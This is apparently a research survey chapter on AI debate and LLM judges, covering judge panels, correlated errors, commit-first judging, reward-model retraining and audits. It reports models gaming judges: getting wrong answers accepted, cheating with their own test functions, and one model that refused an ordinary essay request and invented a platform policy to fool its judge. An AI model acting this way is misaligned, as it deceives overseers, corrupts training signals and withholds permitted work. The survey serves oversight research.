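The best reply to these problems is that they arise because the judge is asked too narrow a question, and a developer can ask a wider one. Irving and colleagues did so in the original proposal, where the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and debates can cover proposed actions as well as questions. In their holiday example, the late passport counts against Bali because the question is where to go. If the question had been which place is warmer, neither debater would have gained by mentioning the passport. With a wide enough question, a critic can win by showing that a right answer rests on a guess, or that a working program would delete someone's files.

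Ren and colleagues could mark final answers nearly mechanically when they had an answer key, but judging the reasoning was much harder and less reliable. They had specialists with doctorates label a sample of solutions, and their panel of AI judges agreed with 75.4% of the labels. The panel missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts that the specialists had identified and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 sound solutions, so about a third of its flags were false. Only one specialist labelled each solution, so some of the disagreements may be the specialist's mistakes.

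Even a judge this unreliable would change the incentives. If a right answer earns a reward only when the judge doesn't flag it, a sound solution keeps 83% of its expected reward and a shortcut keeps 39%. A shortcut then has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt only if it finds the right answer more than about twice as often, whereas slightly more often is enough when the judge looks only at the final answer.

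Those percentages come from models that were not trained to fool the panel. Such training would favour shortcuts that look like derivations, and the judge would miss more of them. A critic could help the judge catch more of them by raising objections the judge can check, such as "this solution never rules out the other candidates". Ren and colleagues had no critic, so we can't tell from their study which effect would be stronger.

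Discouraging shortcuts also reduces the number of right answers. In one study, models received several prompts with instructions to avoid shortcuts and permission to give up on a problem. On hard problems, shortcuts fell from 22.3% of solutions to 6.9% as the prompts became stricter, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, mainly because the models gave up more often. The share of problems with both a right answer and a sound derivation fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. In physics, though, one prompt lowered that share from 26.7% to 20.9%, so it also stopped models from solving problems they could have solved properly.

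Specialists can judge whether a derivation is sound, but questions about what is useful or harmful are harder because the answer depends on who is asking. Michael argues in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that even truthful debate leaves a "specification gap" between what people ask for and what they want. A judge who is not the person asking sees only the request. If the person asking is the judge, the debaters have to know that person's values to choose relevant arguments, and no single debater could suit everyone. Michael sees an "idealization gap" behind this problem, because what people think they want is often not what they want. He therefore rejects the idea that we could solve alignment by asking a truthful model what to do.

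He suggests studying the second gap by having an AI help people reflect on a request and rewrite it, then asking them whether the new version is better. He admits that an AI could manipulate someone into saying yes. A wider question also gives debaters more ways to manipulate people, including the padding and jargon that have already shifted human readers' verdicts in debates about plain facts.

### When the judge stops answering the question

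A human judge might decide a broader question than the one asked. Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* that sufficiently skilled debaters would make this happen nearly every time. In his example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and Alice says 4. Bob instead describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues convincingly that rewarding his answer would be best for the world.

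The argument assumes that the judge cares about consequences, so if enough is at stake, the judge will choose the verdict that does the most good, regardless of the instructions. An ideal debater always has extremely valuable information to offer, so the stakes are always high. That information is rarely relevant to the question. When answers have a length limit, the debater does best to fill its whole answer with the most valuable information it can give the judge.

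A commenter objected that the judge, having read both answers, can name 4 as the winner and still act on Bob's advice. Collman replied that the verdict is also a training signal. If someone asks when to have lunch and one debater answers that the building is on fire, a sensible judge will reward the warning to get more like it. His argument therefore depends on the judge believing that the verdict will shape future answers. This is why one fix he considers, throwing away the answer and keeping only the verdict as feedback, doesn't help.

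A harder objection to meet was that if ignoring questions is bad for the system, a rational judge would know this and refuse to reward it. If the judge rewards it anyway, the cause must be manipulation, which is a familiar problem. Collman answered that a judge who thinks the practice is bad in general can still be persuaded, sometimes correctly, that a particular case is an exception. Because some exceptions are legitimate, a developer who sees the system ignore a question can't tell whether the judge had a good reason or was tricked.

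Collman is more than 99% confident that the problem arises with perfect play and human judges who care about consequences. He is about 70% confident that he hasn't overlooked a simple fix and that developers can't safely ignore the problem in practice. The training runs described earlier don't test his argument, because their judges were AI models with narrow instructions and the proposers were solving mathematics problems. His argument applies most directly to the wide questions that would let a critic report side effects, because a judge who may reward anything useful can reward Bob without breaking any rule.

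He looked for ways to keep the judge focused on the question. Debaters might persuade a judge who always follows rules to break them, and such a judge would bring inflexible values to every other decision. An extra agent could argue for following the rules, but skilled debaters would ignore the question only when they expected that argument to fail. He thinks limiting debates to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions would work in practice. But if the user's question rests on a misunderstanding, the only safe answer may be to say so, and a fixed list of answers might not include that.

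## What panels and other judging procedures add

Several of the failures that survive debate come from the judge: leftover noise, blind spots, and exploits that work whatever the critic writes. A developer can try to reduce them by adding more judges, changing how the judge works, retraining it, or checking some of its verdicts against a more reliable source.

### What a larger panel averages out

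Suppose each of K judges votes wrongly with probability e, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The share of wrong votes is e on average, however large the panel is. Its variance is

e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

which is the same as e(1 − e)[r + (1 − r)/K]. Adding judges shrinks only the second term in the bracket. The r in front of it stays, because it comes from errors the judges share.

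The table shows this for judges who are wrong 20% of the time. The last column uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated votes.

| Panel | Correlation r | Variance of the share of wrong votes | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | – | 0.160 | 20% |
| Seven judges | 0 | 0.023 | 3.3% |
| Seven judges | 0.9 | 0.146 | 19.9% |

A panel of seven judges removes most of the error if the judges' errors are independent, but it is hardly better than one judge if those errors have a correlation of 0.9. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would leave 90% of a single judge's error variance. If most judges overrate a certain kind of answer, a bigger panel will approve it more reliably, just as averaging made a biased score worse.

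### How often judges make the same mistake

The simplest panel is one model asked several times. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured the correlation between repeated votes on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers. They found correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Kenton and colleagues took eight votes per debate in their training runs. The average of eight votes would have 96% of the variance of a single vote at a correlation of 0.95, and 72% at 0.68.

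With the smallest Qwen3 judge, accuracy was 0.463 for one vote, 0.475 for three and 0.482 for five. Because this judge was wrong more often than right, independent votes would have lowered accuracy, to about 0.43 for five. The results on LLMBar are stronger evidence that the votes were not independent. Predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for correlation were off by 0.8.

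The juries of mixed model families that Yang and colleagues tested, which all used the same prompt, also performed worse than they would have if their judges' errors had been independent. In *SLMJURY*, by Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), three-model juries of the best small judges added only 0.06 points when accuracy was already near 89%, and discussion among judges lowered accuracy in every configuration tested.

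Judges can differ much more than that and still fail together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over a fixed list of answers. They checked three language models' verdicts on 84 of the errors Jev was most confident about. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of those verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Some of these errors may be arguable, since most were on items where the human raters had disagreed.

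In the same study, Rao and Callison-Burch tried passing a case to a second judge only when the first was unsure. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, this gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The first judge's confident errors never reach the second judge, and they found that the second judge would usually have made the same error.

### People and AI models as jurors

Voudouris and colleagues proposed, on theoretical grounds, that juries could remedy judge hacking. Carro and colleagues tested the idea with 507 people and over 75,000 verdicts from AI judges. Each judge picked one of two statements on a scientific or technical topic, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and picked again. Some judges then discussed the question in a group.

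| Judges | Accuracy before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Groups of people, plain vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Groups of people, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People who then talked to each other | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who then talked to two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
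| Seven varied AI judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Weighted voting has the highest final score among human judges, but most of its 19-point rise comes from debate, because the score before the debate is also a group vote. Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards from people in two of the conditions. Individually, those people were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. A plain vote raises that by about one point and a weighted vote by about four. The percentages are consistent with a total of 72 groups, which would mean that weighted voting gave the right answer in two more groups than plain voting.

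Weighting by confidence might help, because people whose confidence was 75 or higher after the debate were right 74% of the time. Discussion produced no measurable improvement.

No panel method significantly improved group accuracy for AI judges overall, and going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. The experiment's design made improvement difficult. The experimenters used prompts to give each AI judge a true or false belief about the topic, and gave each panel a one-judge majority, which held the false belief in half the panels. If judges mostly stick to the beliefs they were given, a majority vote will be right about half the time at any panel size. So the experiment is a good test of how voting affects a shared bias, but it doesn't reliably indicate how well an ordinary panel would do.

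Discussion raised the accuracy of varied panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, though it had been 61.3% before the debate. In panels of copies, a judge in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer whether or not the judge was right. With seven copies, minority judges who were right abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, and those who were wrong switched to it only 8.6% of the time. In the varied panels, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The varied judges differed in both model and assigned persona, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Forcing copies to agree did the most harm, lowering accuracy in panels of three from 49.0% to 44.0%.

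Debate also pushed some AI judges further toward a false belief they had been given. Under a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. By contrast, a single adviser who argued for the truth only half the time raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under a false belief from 11% to 21%. One possible reason is that a debate always includes a case for the side a biased judge already favours. But the prompt told these judges both to answer from their assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if given strong reasons, so part of the effect may come from following the first instruction.

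The study used debaters that had not been trained to win. Training would give a proposer the chance to look for mistakes that all the judges make.

### Tricks that carry over between judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model against a panel of judges with no critic. The model answered school mathematics problems with its reasoning suppressed, which kept its accuracy near 20%. It was rewarded only if judges from three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) all accepted its answer. Over training, the share of its wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while its accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge, which was not used for the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

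Zhou argues that each judge rates how plausible an answer looks, and that these ratings largely agree. Under any voting rule where an extra "accept" can never hurt an answer, making the answer look more plausible can then only help it. Requiring unanimity makes acceptance harder, but the model still has to do the same thing to get it, which is to make its answer look plausible.

Training against more careful judges can teach models better tricks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained other models to score well with the smaller judges. Models learned to exploit judges that scored without reasoning first at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though this took longer with larger judges.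 Models trained with judges that reasoned first scored well even with gpt-oss-120b, but when the experimenters read the outputs, they found that the models had done so by tricking it.

When asked for an essay on personal habits, one model refused, printed a line marking the end of its response, added a note approving of the refusal, and made up a platform policy that banned essays. All 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected followed this pattern. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it. The refusing model also beat the baseline on about 90% of creative writing prompts in a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

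The transfer probably happened partly because the small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Without that step, models that fooled the small judges no longer fooled gpt-oss-120b. But GPT-4.1 had no role in the training, so this can't fully explain the transfer.

This weakens a natural safeguard, checking a trained debater's win rate with a judge that wasn't used in its training. In the self-play experiment on short stories, the debaters' success carried over to a second judge, probably because they had learned to quote more evidence. A trick that works on every judge would carry over just as well, so someone has to read the speeches to tell the two apart.

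Neither experiment had an opponent. The forged notes resemble the impersonation in the Gemini runs, which did not develop when a real critic was present. A critic could also easily point out that no essay exists. The plausible arithmetic in Zhou's study would be harder to expose, because the critic would have to find the mistake.

### Judges who answer first

A judge that reads a proposed answer before thinking about the question tends to favor it. Zhou found that telling the judge to rework the problem with the proposed answer in view didn't help much, and it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the proposed answer.

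When answers can be matched exactly, a judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This judge solved about 93% of them, so a false acceptance rate above about 7% would mean it wasn't working independently.

In a further run, Zhou hid the proposed answer until the judge had solved the problem, then used the judge's verdict as the reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The procedure stopped the model from learning to deceive but did not make it better at mathematics, as its accuracy stayed roughly the same.

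How well committing first works depends on the judge's own ability. For each programming problem, Zhou selected the program the judge rated highest out of 16, then compared the share of selected programs the judge approved with the share that worked. Committing first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, which got most of the problems wrong itself.

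In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) found both outcomes with one strong judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A search generated 96 programs for each task in batches of eight, basing each batch on the best-scoring programs from the previous one. The score combined the judge's opinion with the results of a few visible tests. The table counts programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed hidden tests, in two runs per task.

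| Task | Ordinary judging | Judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the winning program wrongly merged intervals that don't touch. The ordinary judge found the faulty line, described exactly what it did, and gave the program full marks for that behavior. In the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input. One of the two runs ended with programs that were only as correct as the judge's solution, though their scores stayed near perfect.

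Gozel suggests testing the judge by having it solve the tasks a few times and marking its solutions against hidden checks, which costs pennies. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one attempt out of three, so the complete success on that task may have been partly luck. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved it in all three attempts and was barely fooled even without committing first. Neither judge solved the duration task.

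This limits the procedure's use in debate, which is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone. The judge in the Gemini runs could solve about 66% of the problems. A proposer rewarded for matching that judge's answers would do best by predicting them, mistakes included, and would be right about 66% of the time, whereas debate training reached 74.7%. A judge could commit to something smaller, such as its own calculation of the disputed step, before reading either side's claims about it. That would keep the benefit of independence on questions the judge can answer, but these experiments didn't test it.

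### Retraining the judge

A judge that never changes gives the proposer a fixed target. The obvious fix is to retrain the judge as the proposer's answers change. Most evidence on this comes from reward models, which learn from human preferences how to score outputs.

Retraining the reward model can help with extremal failures even without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimization as a mismatch between the outputs a reward model learned from and those it now scores. Its method refits the reward model in stages, giving more weight to old examples that resemble what the language model currently writes. This reached a higher final reward than ordinary training, which stalled early. Reweighting can't help with a kind of answer that never appeared in the old examples.

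Retraining reward models on fresh feedback helps more. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this over several rounds and found that over-optimization tended to decrease as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. However, some ways of starting the model in each new round often failed to undo early damage, so retraining may come too late if a developer waits until hacking is obvious.

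A judge improves much less when trained on its own verdicts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tested a reward model that kept updating on labels it had produced itself. The improvement over a fixed reward model was quite limited, which the paper attributes to the source of the labels. Adding information from the policy being trained gave consistently better results.

Retraining can even make a blind spot worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that a model's outputs earn a score now and also become the data that shape later scores. The full value of an output to the model is therefore

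current score + effect of this output on future scores

Ordinary training does not account for the second part. The model quickly shifts toward whatever the reward model currently overrates, those outputs fill the next round's data, and retraining can reinforce the reward model's error. In Gauthier and colleagues' smaller experiments, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. They add a penalty based on how an output would shift the reward model, which prevented the collapse in simulations and in training with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

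Retraining a debate judge requires correct labels from outside the debate, because a judge retrained on verdicts from debates that a bluffing critic won would learn to trust the bluff.

### Auditing some of the verdicts

If the labels are expensive, a developer can buy a few and choose where to use them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that some information beyond the training record is necessary. A checker could accept exactly the same answers in two worlds, one where all of them are right and one where some are wrong. Training would produce the same rewards, updates and logs in both, so no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two. Nor can any adjustment based on the record guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of right answers.

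Debate weakens this result a little, because the transcript contains the critic's objections as well as the verdict, and a critic that can recognize errors will object differently in the two worlds. But if the judge ignores a true objection, or the critic has stopped raising it because it never wins, the developer again has a record that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Moya and colleagues audit accepted answers to check whether they were right, then use those labels to correct the training update. Without the correction, a language model's reward rose during training while its accuracy fell, and the correction reversed this. Their experiments also show that auditing only some of the accepted answers can reduce accepted errors and make right answers more common.

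The choice of which answers to audit matters a great deal. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems by supplying its own test function. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training pushes it toward attempts that score above the others. Training therefore pushes the model nearly seven times as hard toward a cheat that is the only passing attempt as toward one that is among 12 passing attempts. The paper's method starts with the problems where the fewest attempts passed and checks every passing attempt on each until it reaches its budget, about a third of all passing attempts.

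The penalty for a caught cheat matters just as much. Let a be the reward for passing and b the reward for failing. If four of 16 attempts at a problem cheat and the other 12 fail, giving the caught cheats b leaves every attempt with the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Li and colleagues give them 2b − a instead, so training discourages cheating exactly as strongly as it would have encouraged it if the cheats had passed. In a debate where rewards run from 0 to 1, a caught cheat would get −1.

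Cheating began at about 24% of attempts. With both choices in place, it fell to nearly zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. Random audits with the same penalty and budget rule left cheating between 36% and 56% late in training and used about twice as many checks.

Both studies assume that the quick check never rejects a right answer. A bluffing critic causes that error, so a developer using debate would have to audit some of the critic's wins too. Neither study included a critic, so they don't show how an audit should change the critic's reward. If the judge accepted a wrong answer, a critic that pointed out the flaw should get a different reward from one that missed it.

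An audit also needs its stronger check to be correct. For programs, that check can be a set of hidden tests. For a research plan or a long argument, it might be a team of experts who spend a week on one answer. If the experts share the judge's blind spot, they will approve the same wrong answers.
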